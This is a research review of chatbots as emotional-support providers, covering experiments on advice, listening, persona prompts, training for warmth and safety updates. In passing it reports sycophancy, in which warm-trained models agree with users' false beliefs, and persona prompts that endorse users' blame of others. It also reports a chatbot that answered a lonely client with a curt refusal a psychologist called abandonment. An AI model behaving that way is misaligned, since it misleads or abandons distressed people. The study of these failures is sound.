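People who aren't given clinical instructions may also judge replies differently. In *HEART* (2026), raters compared replies from 16 models with replies by human participants in 300 emotional support conversations. The raters didn't know which replies came from models, and were told only to choose the message that best continued the conversation in a natural and empathic way. They preferred the model's reply in 46.8% of comparisons and the human's in 35.8%, and the rest were ties. But the human replies came from only 12 people, and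 the raters, like those who produce preference data, were judging support meant for someone else.

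## Experiments on how recipients respond to advice

People who receive a supportive message can report whether it made them feel better, while outside raters can only guess. Some researchers have shown people a single message and asked how they felt right afterwards. Others have let people talk to a chatbot and followed up with them weeks later. Advice has done better in the single-message experiments than in the follow-ups.

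### Practical suggestions in comforting messages

The most direct evidence in favour of advice comes from five studies with 1,233 participants, published in the journal *Emotion* by psychologists at the University of Manchester and Durham University. The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) describes how the researchers compared comforting messages written by people with messages from ChatGPT 4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The messages responded to everyday scenarios, such as missing out on a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house. The researchers did not tell participants who or what had written each message.

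In scenarios involving anger or fear, participants found the chatbots' messages more supportive than the human writers' messages and felt more positive after reading them. For sadness, the chatbots and the human writers did equally well.

To find out why, the researchers tested messages with and without emotional validation, such as "I totally understand why you feel sad". Validation made no difference to how helpful people found a message. Specific suggestions that people could act on made them feel better, whether the suggestions came from a person or a chatbot.

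Neither the university nor the abstract of *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, apparently an earlier version of the same research, gives effect sizes, so the benefit of suggestions could be large or small. The abstract lists 196 participants in the validation study and 188 in the study of suggestions. If half of the 196 read messages with validation and half read messages without it, the study had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations and would often have missed a smaller one. If everyone read both versions, the study was more sensitive. Validation may therefore still help a little.

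The earlier abstract also reports that the chatbots' messages led to more emotional improvement than people's did, with no exception for sadness. The published result excludes sadness, which matters for the student who failed a test, because that student may well be sad rather than angry or afraid.

What the researchers counted as a suggestion also matters. The university's examples are breathing techniques, step-by-step ways to reframe a thought, and practical next steps. The first two help a person manage a feeling but don't change the problem. Most of GPT-4o's six tips were about the problem, such as speaking to the teacher or drawing up a study plan. "Forgive yourself" is about the feeling but includes no steps for doing it, so it may be closer to the general reassurance that the researchers found less useful.

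The experiments are also a poor test of listening, because someone who reads a single message can't reply. The results don't show that more suggestions are better, since one breathing exercise might have helped as much as six tips. A message with steps is usually longer than one without, so unless the researchers kept the lengths equal, some of the benefit could have come from the extra text.

### Feeling heard and feeling better

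*AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) gives an almost opposite account of what chatbots do well. Participants described a situation they were dealing with and received a reply from another person or from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time. The chatbot's replies made them feel more heard than the human replies did. Other people who rated the replies found that the chatbot offered more emotional support, while the human writers were quicker to make practical suggestions.

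In the Manchester and Durham research, usable suggestions seemed to explain the chatbots' advantage, but in this experiment the chatbot had an advantage while holding back on them. The results may not conflict, because feeling heard is a different outcome from feeling calmer or happier. A breathing exercise could calm someone who still feels that nobody has understood them. The two teams may also have classified replies differently, since a breathing exercise could count as either a practical suggestion or emotional support. They also tested different chatbots, which may have tended to reply differently.

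Both findings make it hard to say that chatbots in general give too much advice, because a chatbot that seems directive to a therapist can seem restrained compared with an ordinary person trying to help.

Yin and colleagues also found that people felt less heard when they learned that a message came from AI. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* calls this the "AI penalty" and describes similar results from the psychologist Anat Perry, in which many people preferred the human communicator even when the words were identical. This may be because people value the time and effort another person gives them. In the Manchester and Durham studies, many participants correctly guessed which messages came from a chatbot, and this did not seem to reduce the benefit. Perhaps guessing has a weaker effect than being told, or a breathing exercise works just as well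 whoever suggests it. ChatGPT users know they are talking to an AI, so ratings from people who don't know the source probably overstate how heard those users would feel.

### Longer replies and empathy ratings

Differences in length make many comparisons between chatbots and people hard to interpret. The best-known example is a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, which compared ChatGPT's and physicians' answers to 195 questions from a medical forum on Reddit. Health professionals rated 45% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with about 5% of the physicians' answers. ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words, while the physicians' averaged 52.

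A physician who answers a stranger's question in 52 words has little room for sympathy after the medical content. The ratings may therefore reflect how much time the physicians had, or chose to spend, more than how well they could comfort someone. Length could also affect the ratings directly. A long reply from a person is a sign of effort, and raters who don't know the source may mistakenly read a chatbot's long reply the same way.

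In a 2023 study, Howe and colleagues took 50 questions from ten advice columns and showed 404 people the columnist's answer and one from ChatGPT. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gives better advice* reports that people found ChatGPT's answers more balanced, comprehensive, empathetic and helpful. Those answers were about twice as long as the columnists', which could have affected the ratings. Howe and colleagues ran a second survey in which they kept ChatGPT's answers to roughly the columnists' length, about 140 words, and got the same pattern of results.

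This is good evidence that people didn't prefer ChatGPT's advice only because it was longer, though length may still have mattered. A columnist also writes to entertain readers, which is a disadvantage when replies are compared on empathy. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reports that most participants still said they would rather talk to a human about their own problems.

Later research has mostly compared whole replies. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked language models' advice above the top-voted advice on Reddit, both overall and on effectiveness, warmth and whether they would seek advice from the source again. GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. A more controlled method could use one of the paper's prompts, which has a model revise a human comment to follow a reviewer's note, keeping the length within 15% of the original and adding only one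 brief example if the reviewer asks for a concrete step. Comparing a comment before and after that edit would come close to measuring what a single suggestion adds.

### A trial with a follow-up

The experiments so far measured reactions within minutes. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, followed up with participants two to three weeks later.

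Participants first chose health, careers or relationships as their topic. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine groups. In eight groups, people discussed a personal problem on their topic. These groups covered every combination of whether the prompt emphasised safety, whether it asked for actionable or general advice, and whether the model received personal information about the participant. The ninth was a control group, in which people talked about their hobbies or interests.

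At the follow-up, 75.6% of people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. A later version of the trial had 6,474 participants and two more models. The table compares the two versions. The later figures come from *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動* (山下, 2026), a Japanese news report.

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,302 | 6,474 |
| Models | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro |
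| Followed advice about a problem | 75.6% | 74.6% to 79.3% |
| Followed advice about a hobby | 59.5% | 55.4% |
| Wellbeing straight after the chat | Lower than in the hobby group | Lower than in the hobby group |
| Wellbeing two to three weeks later | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Nearly 80% of the people who discussed a problem said they had followed advice, but so did more than half of those who only chatted about a hobby. Participants reported their own behaviour, and some may have said yes to be agreeable or counted things they would have done anyway. The difference between the groups, about 16 percentage points in the first version, is therefore a better guide than the 80% figure to how much discussing a problem influenced people.

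People don't follow everything a chatbot suggests. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people adopted moral advice less often when the AI justified it badly. In the trial, though, even among people with the most severe problems, 62% reported following the advice.

Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires on mood, health and related matters into one wellbeing score. Immediately after the chat, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower, relative to their starting scores, than those who had discussed a hobby. Scores of this type usually have a standard deviation of about 1, so the difference is small. The abstract says that personal advice "temporarily reduced well-being", but elsewhere the researchers describe a temporary boost after both kinds of conversation. People who discussed a problem may therefore have felt better than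 before, but improved less than those who discussed a hobby.

By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, with a plausible range from 0.07 worse to 0.04 better. This range rules out all but a very small average benefit over a chat about hobbies. The researchers also checked whether a few people had been seriously harmed despite the small average difference. Between 6% and 8% of participants got noticeably worse on short screening questionnaires for depression or anxiety, at similar rates in every group.

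People in the trial who said they had followed the AI's advice improved more than people who hadn't, but the same was true in the hobby group. In both groups, those who said they had followed the advice may have been more motivated to change something in their lives, or more inclined to give the researchers good news. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the trial slightly differently, as showing that following AI advice brought no measurable benefit.

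### Why the trial does not settle the question of advice

The trial compared talking about a problem with talking about something pleasant. It did not test advice against listening, because both conversations contained suggestions. People in the hobby group received about 0.4 pieces of advice per exchange, although the researchers had instructed the chatbot only to stay on the subject. This suggests that GPT-4o tends to give advice even when nobody has mentioned a problem.

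The more relevant comparison, between actionable and general advice, showed no difference in whether people followed the advice or in their wellbeing, then or later. This is only weak evidence against the Manchester and Durham finding that specific suggestions help, because both versions of the chatbot gave almost the same amount of advice. Luettgau and colleagues measured advice density, the number of actionable suggestions relative to the length of the conversation. Asking for actionable advice raised it by an estimated 0.02, while the gap between the problem and hobby groups was 0.52.

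The chatbot's average message was about as long for people who followed its advice as for people who didn't. People were somewhat more likely to act after conversations with a higher density of advice. Neither message length nor density of advice was randomised, so a person who asked for concrete help might have received more suggestions and also been readier to act on them.

The outcome was also very broad, covering anxiety, mood and life in general, so good advice about a difficult manager might improve someone's working week without changing their score. Two other trials found effects on narrower measures. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), distress about the breakup had fallen 9.8 points a month after one session with a chatbot designed to help people reframe their beliefs, compared with 7.3 in the control group. The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation,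 based on an exploratory analysis of the 173 people who responded. The Manchester and Durham researchers counted reframing a thought as actionable support, so having something specific to do may have had a lasting effect here.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, a wellbeing app, over six weeks. By the end, people with the app reported more positive feelings than the control group, by about a third of a standard deviation, but no fewer negative ones. These products were purpose-built, and neither result shows how much advice contributed. Still, the results make it harder to conclude from the GPT-4o trial that chatbot conversations can't have lasting benefits.

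### Matching the reply to what the person wants

An average can hide the fact that a suggestion helps some people and annoys others. In a hypothetical group of 100 people who write about a bad day, 70 feel two points better after a concrete suggestion, and 30, who wanted someone to listen, feel one point worse. The average gain is 1.1 points, so researchers would conclude that suggestions work. A chatbot that gave the suggestion only to the 70 would raise the average gain to 1.4 points, even if it did nothing for the other 30, and higher if it listened to them well.

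The simplest way to tell these people apart is to ask, as GPT-4.5 did with the student, but some people will find the question tiresome or leave before answering it. In the example, a question that made everyone 0.3 points worse off would cancel the gain.

However, people may want support that doesn't help them. Pauw and colleagues (2025) studied whether people who share an emotion get the type of support they want, and how the strength of the emotion affects what they want. Their title, given in Simply Psychology's *Dynamics of interpersonal emotion regulation*, refers to support that is "desired (but not necessarily helpful)". An angry person might want a friend to agree that their boss is terrible, then feel angrier when the friend does. A chatbot that always gave people their preferred type of reply could have the same effect.

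Wanting advice and wanting to be heard may also often go together. Amat-Lefort and colleagues surveyed 1,343 people in seven countries who used chatbots for emotional support. Those who agreed that their chatbot gave useful recommendations and helped them find actionable steps also tended to agree that they could express their feelings without fear of judgement, and the statistical analysis grouped all three statements together. The survey gives no sign that these users divide into those who want advice and those who want to be heard. However, people who like their chatbot may praise everything about it, and the survey measured opinions of a product rather than what people wanted at a particular moment.

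In the GPT-4o trial, Luettgau and colleagues tested a related kind of matching by giving the model a participant's details and questionnaire answers. This raised the share of participants who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Wellbeing at the follow-up was 0.05 higher than without the information, but still no higher than in the hobby group. The information helped the model fit its advice to the person, but the researchers did not test whether the model could identify when to withhold advice.

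### How recipients and clinicians can both be right

Clinicians have criticised chatbots for offering solutions too early, while many recipients rate the same kind of reply highly. The two groups are often judging different things. Someone who reports feeling calmer after reading one message about an untidy house is a reliable source on how they feel at that moment. A therapist reading a transcript is thinking further ahead, for example about whether the client will come back.

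If the student failed the test because they had been up every night looking after a sick parent, a breathing exercise might help them this evening, and they could honestly rate the reply five out of five. A therapist could still be right that a study plan was the wrong advice and that asking one question would have revealed why.

Recipients are also less able to notice some kinds of harm. The psychologist Desmond Ong told the Association for Psychological Science that validating language can be very harmful in the wrong context, such as when someone is considering suicide. The person reading it may still find it kind. Ong also worries that people who always take their problems to a chatbot won't learn to handle them alone.

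That second worry is about what might happen over months or years. The GPT-4o trial found no sign of lasting harm, but it followed people for at most three weeks after one conversation, and a filter removed potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. Most participants had fairly low-stakes problems, and the researchers did not recruit people in treatment. The results are a reasonable guide to what happens when an ordinary adult asks ChatGPT about a career move, but a much weaker guide to what happens when a person with depression confides in it every night.

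## Attempts to change the style for emotional conversations

Developers can try to change how a chatbot responds to distress by instructing it or training it further. Most tested attempts aimed to make replies warmer, safer or more varied. Few researchers counted words or suggestions, so a chatbot could pass many of these tests and still give the student six tips.

### Friend and therapist prompts

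One sentence in the system prompt can change the kind of support a model gives. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer 2,991 Reddit posts, half from communities for venting and half from communities for advice. The model answered each post once with no system prompt, once as a close friend of the writer and once as the writer's licensed therapist. Two LLM judges rated 8,930 of the replies on nine behaviours, which the researchers combined into three measures.

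- Soothe covers comfort, such as validating the person's feelings, calming them or affirming their worth.
- Reframe covers offering another interpretation, explaining some psychology or gently disagreeing about who is to blame.
- Endorse covers agreeing with the person's view of other people's motives or faults, or raising the emotional temperature.

If the student had blamed the teacher, an example of soothing would be "it makes sense that you're upset", an example of reframing would be "the teacher may not have realised the class was lost", and an example of endorsing the blame would be "your teacher clearly doesn't care". The table shows how many standard deviations each prompt moved the replies from the default.

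| Prompt | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

Both prompts made the replies more soothing, but the friend prompt increased agreement with people's interpretations, while the therapist prompt reduced it. The shifts are modest. A change of 0.21 standard deviations would move a typical reply from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Replies written with the friend prompt presented guesses about motives or outcomes as fact 13 percentage points more often than those written with the therapist prompt. The gap in agreement was wider for the venting posts, whose writers may be the most likely to want a friend's response.

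The difference in endorsement remained after the researchers adjusted for reply length, but the smaller difference in soothing between the two personas did not. The difference in soothing may have arisen simply because one persona wrote longer replies.

Ordinary readers had trouble noticing the endorsement. Ninety-four American adults each read one post and its three replies, and looked for the same nine behaviours. By majority vote, they detected 18 of the 30 instances (60%) that two clinically trained annotators had both marked as endorsement. With so few instances, the true rate could plausibly be between 42% and 75%. The two annotators agreed only moderately about endorsement, so it is hard to judge even with training.

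The adults rated the friend's and therapist's replies about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. If the raters who produce preference data are similar, training a reward model on their choices would do little to make it penalise endorsement.

Chi and colleagues did not measure advice-giving. Explaining why people catastrophise after a failure would count as reframing, but a study plan would not count towards any of their three measures. A therapist prompt might therefore improve all three scores without removing the six tips.

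### Therapy prompts and professional standards

A much more detailed prompt does not necessarily bring a chatbot up to the standards therapists must meet. In *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024), seven peer counsellors, laypeople trained in cognitive behavioural therapy, spent 18 months trying to write one. They first told GPT-3 to follow the manual they had trained with, then revised the prompt after weekly discussions. They later tried newer GPT models, Llama 3 and Claude 3, and held 110 sessions in which they acted as their own clients.

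Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025) analysed those discussions in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*. They also had three licensed psychologists review 27 simulated sessions, in which a prompted model replied as the counsellor to messages from real clients. The researchers identified 15 recurring problems, two of which concern length and advice. Replies were so long that one psychologist found a session "more like a lecture than a therapy session", and the models imposed solutions without asking for context. One peer counsellor complained that the model kept offering advice when nobody needed it.

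The models also agreed too readily. When a client said that their father seemed to wish they had never been born, the chatbot treated the belief as a heavy burden and did not question it. All three psychologists thought this made things worse.

Some of the 15 problems would be difficult for any prompt to fix. The practitioners objected to phrases such as "I understand" because a program has no self that could understand anything. But a chatbot that avoided all such phrases would probably seem cold, which they also criticised.

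Iftikhar and colleagues did not compare the prompted models with unprompted ones or report how often each problem occurred. Their findings show that problems can persist despite careful prompting, but not whether prompting reduces them. They also tested old models, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

### Training models to vary their support

Zhou and colleagues tried to stop models from overusing particular support strategies, such as questions or suggestions. They trained small Llama and Qwen models on conversations in which the human supporter's strategy was known. After supervised fine-tuning came reinforcement learning with GRPO, using a reward based on several sampled replies to the same conversation. Leaving out the usual penalty for departing from the earlier model, the reward is

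c + (1 − e / log n), if at least one sampled reply used the human supporter's strategy

c + e / log n, if none did

Here c is the share of replies that used the same strategy as the human supporter, and n is the number of available strategies (eight in the main dataset). The entropy e measures how varied the chosen strategies were. It is zero if every reply used the same strategy and log n if the replies were spread evenly over all n strategies.

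Suppose the human supporter asked a question, and the model writes ten replies. If all ten ask questions, the reward is 1 + 1 = 2. If six ask questions and four make suggestions, it is about 0.6 + 0.68 = 1.28. If all ten make suggestions, the reward is 0, but if five make suggestions and five offer reassurance, it is 0.33. The reward is therefore higher for consistent replies when the model is right at least some of the time, and for varied replies when it is always wrong.

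The printed formula gives every reply to a conversation the same reward, apart from the penalty. GRPO would then have almost nothing to learn from, so the researchers presumably scored individual replies in a way the equations don't show.

The next table gives the results on the main dataset. Accuracy is a score out of 100 for matching the human supporter's strategy. Bias is Kang and colleagues' measure, where lower is better.

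| Method | Qwen accuracy | Qwen bias | Llama accuracy | Llama bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 8.1 | 2.22 | 7.6 | 2.34 |
| Prompt with two examples | 12.4 | 1.19 | 12.6 | 0.81 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.1 | 1.79 | 21.8 | 1.30 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 26.3 | 1.73 | 22.7 | 1.27 |
| New reward | 26.2 | 1.12 | 24.3 | 1.03 |

Training with the new reward reduced bias more than the other kinds of training did, without losing accuracy. But putting two example conversations in the prompt reduced bias about as much for Qwen and even more for Llama. Compared with this prompting, training mainly improved accuracy, which remained low. In a small human evaluation of 50 dialogues, annotators found the new model's reply more satisfying in 41% of comparisons and the ordinary GRPO model's in 25%.

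The researchers did not measure reply length, and reducing bias does not necessarily reduce the amount of advice. If a model asked too many questions, the same training could make it offer more suggestions.

Training a model on human replies can also go wrong if the examples are poor. Kumar and colleagues trained versions of Olmo 3 to imitate Reddit users' replies to people seeking advice. These versions varied their approach more than the original, but they often encouraged bad decisions when being supportive and became cynical when challenging people. People experienced in giving advice ranked each version above the original only about a quarter of the time.

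The researchers got better results by training in two stages. They first trained the model on AI-written replies selected for matching the human approach, then rewarded it for the quality of its advice. Raters expected this version to help people more in the long run than the original, and thought advice seekers would like the two about equally at first, but they also saw more potential for harm in its replies.

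A chatbot can also fail people by giving too little practical help. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) describes someone who has just lost their job, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. A reply that only tells them to take time to process the loss leaves out the urgent step of applying for unemployment benefits. To detect such replies, raters ignored every purely supportive sentence and judged whether the rest was still an adequate answer.

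A version of Olmo 2 trained only with supervised fine-tuning failed this test 52.3% of the time when people were distressed and also faced a hard practical constraint. After preference training with DPO, it failed 13.8% of the time. This is unusually direct evidence that preference training can add practical help to emotional replies, but it doesn't show whether DPO also added unwanted advice.

Ariel and Laban separately tested whether models replace emotional support with unrequested problem-solving, using 35 scenarios in which the user needed only support. The worst of 18 models did so in 41.9% of its replies. Some models that almost never left out practical help when people needed it also had substantial rates. Simply making models give more or less advice would therefore reduce one failure but increase the other.

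### OpenAI's October 2025 update

The best-documented change to a commercial chatbot concerned more serious distress than that caused by a failed test. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to GPT-5 that covered psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on AI. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies and trained the model to follow them. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal replies or rating the model's replies.

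OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its guides became 65% to 80% less common. The table shows this estimate beside two other measurements.

| Area | Estimated fall in recent use | Fall according to clinicians | Acceptable replies in automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

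The first and third measurements compare the new model with the GPT-5 version from August, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o. The clinicians' comparison and the automated tests also used deliberately difficult conversations, so the three columns measure different things.

The 65% fall is relative, and OpenAI does not give the starting rate, so bad replies could have gone from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI also wrote the guides, trained the model on them and judged its replies against them. The clinicians' ratings are a somewhat more independent check and still show a considerable improvement, though the clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

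The update had little effect on scores in a test of factual knowledge. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%.

These figures don't measure length. One of OpenAI's sample replies from the updated model, to a user who believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts, is about 370 words. It has several headings, a five-step grounding exercise and two bulleted lists. The advice is appropriate because the user urgently needs guidance, but a frightened person might struggle to read so much text. Another sample, for a user who prefers talking to AI over people, is about 90 words and ends with a question.

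### Whether warmth costs accuracy

Making a chatbot warmer could also make it less likely to correct people. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations, making the style warmer but keeping the content the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations.

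The warm models gave wrong answers to factual and medical questions more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the message expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, because the warm models were more likely to agree with it. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is above the overall average.

The warm models' replies were also shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, so warm replies do not have to be long. Longer replies were slightly more accurate, but adjusting for length reduced the average accuracy gap only to 7.0 points. When the researchers instead trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, accuracy stayed about the same or improved. Asking for warmth in a system prompt had a smaller and less consistent effect than training did.

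Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, blame the training data instead. They trained three models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, and accuracy often fell even when they didn't change the tone. Llama 3.1 8B scored 39% on school mathematics before this training, 25% after training on the original replies, and 41% after training on warm ones.

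The two teams' controls may have given different results because different models wrote the replies. GPT-4o rewrote the conversations for the cold models, while the unaltered replies came from older versions of ChatGPT and may have been worse examples. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations.

The second experiment is a cleaner test of tone. GPT-4o answered the same 4,803 prompts twice, once warmly throughout and once in a tone suited to the task, such as direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support. On a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, all three models scored 9 to 23 percentage points lower after training on the uniformly warm answers than before it. Each scored higher with the varied tone than with the uniformly warm one. Warmth itself therefore probably does some damage when a model applies it to everything, although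 most other tests showed much smaller differences.

Prompts produced a similar result. Telling GPT-4o mini to be warm about emotions but direct about facts preserved nearly all of its accuracy in mathematics. But even with the best of the eight prompts, GPT-4o mini still gave the answer that agreed with the user 89% of the time on a sycophancy test, and Llama did so 77% of the time.

### What users can do

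Users can choose a style setting if the app offers one, save a standing instruction, or say in a message what kind of reply they want. None of these experiments tested the built-in style settings of ChatGPT or Claude on emotional messages, so the best available evidence comes from researchers' own prompts.

Layout and length seem fairly easy to change. Most models stopped using lists when Freeburg told them to, and GPT-5.4 gave very brief replies when Qi asked for them. The kind of support is harder to change. Kumar and colleagues told Olmo 3 how comforting or challenging a human adviser had been in the same situation, then had it write six replies. This roughly tripled the share of situations in which at least one reply challenged the person constructively, but only to about 22%.

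The results from Chi and colleagues suggest that it is better to ask a chatbot for specific behaviour than to give it a role. Telling it to "talk to me like a friend" may lead it to agree with the user more as well as offer comfort. One possible standing instruction, which nobody has tested, is "When I'm upset, listen first and ask before giving advice. Don't assume I'm right about other people's motives."

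A standing instruction still applies on days when the person wants a plan. Adding "I just need to vent" or "What should I do first?" to a message is more precise, though a model may still not follow it. People also have to know what they want and have the energy to say so. The peer counsellors in the Brown study could redirect a chatbot when it made mistakes, but one attributed this to being "knowledgeable enough". Someone in distress may not be able to do the same, so the chatbot's default style still matters.

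It is unclear how long an instruction keeps working. Chi and colleagues analysed only first replies, and Ariel and Laban tested single messages. OpenAI did test long conversations, but for safety rather than style, and estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in them. To find out, researchers could give a model one instruction at the start of a conversation and count the words, suggestions and questions in its first, tenth and thirtieth replies. If the suggestions gradually returned, users would need to repeat the instruction.

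### Three short replies to the failed test

The student wrote, "I'm going through a tough time after failing a test." These three replies are illustrations and do not come from any chatbot or experiment.

- Listening: "I'm sorry. That sounds really discouraging. I'm here if you want to tell me more about it."
- Asking what is wanted: "I'm sorry about the test. Would you like to talk about how you're feeling, or think about what to do next?"
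- One concrete suggestion: "I'm sorry about the test. When you feel up to it, ask your teacher which topics cost you the most marks. The rest can wait."

The first reply suits someone who is still telling the story or has said that they don't want advice. It would frustrate a student who had asked how to pass the retake.

The second option is probably the safest for the message as written, because the student hasn't asked for anything. It works best once, because if the student answers "I don't know", another question about their preferences would feel like filling in a form. The chatbot could invite them to say more instead.

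The third fits when the student asks what to do, or when waiting would make them miss something, such as tomorrow's deadline to sign up for a retake. The Manchester and Durham experiments support offering something specific, but that could also be a way to calm down before facing the teacher. One suggestion is easier to act on than six, and the student can ask for more.

All three replies are meant for a student who is disappointed but safe. If the message had been "I failed and I can't see the point of going on", a brief acknowledgement would not be enough. The chatbot would need to ask directly whether the student was thinking about suicide. It should also give a crisis line or emergency number and encourage the student to contact someone who could be with them. The therapists in the study by Scholich and colleagues wanted this directness, but Anthropic discourages safety assessment questions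 in its prompt for Claude.

Iftikhar and colleagues describe a simulated session in which a short, polite reply failed. The client said they felt lonely and that it was too depressing. The chatbot said it was sorry but unable to help, and recommended talking to a professional or a trusted person. A psychologist called this abandonment, because the client was already distressed about rejection. The chatbot should have explained its limits with compassion and given a number such as 988, the American crisis line.

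OpenAI acknowledges that signs of danger can be subtle, spread across several messages or buried in ordinary conversation. A student might mention giving away their belongings, then half an hour later say only "I'm just tired." "That sounds hard" would be a reasonable reply to the second message alone, but not to the two together. Even if the student has asked the chatbot to listen without giving advice, it should still offer urgent help.
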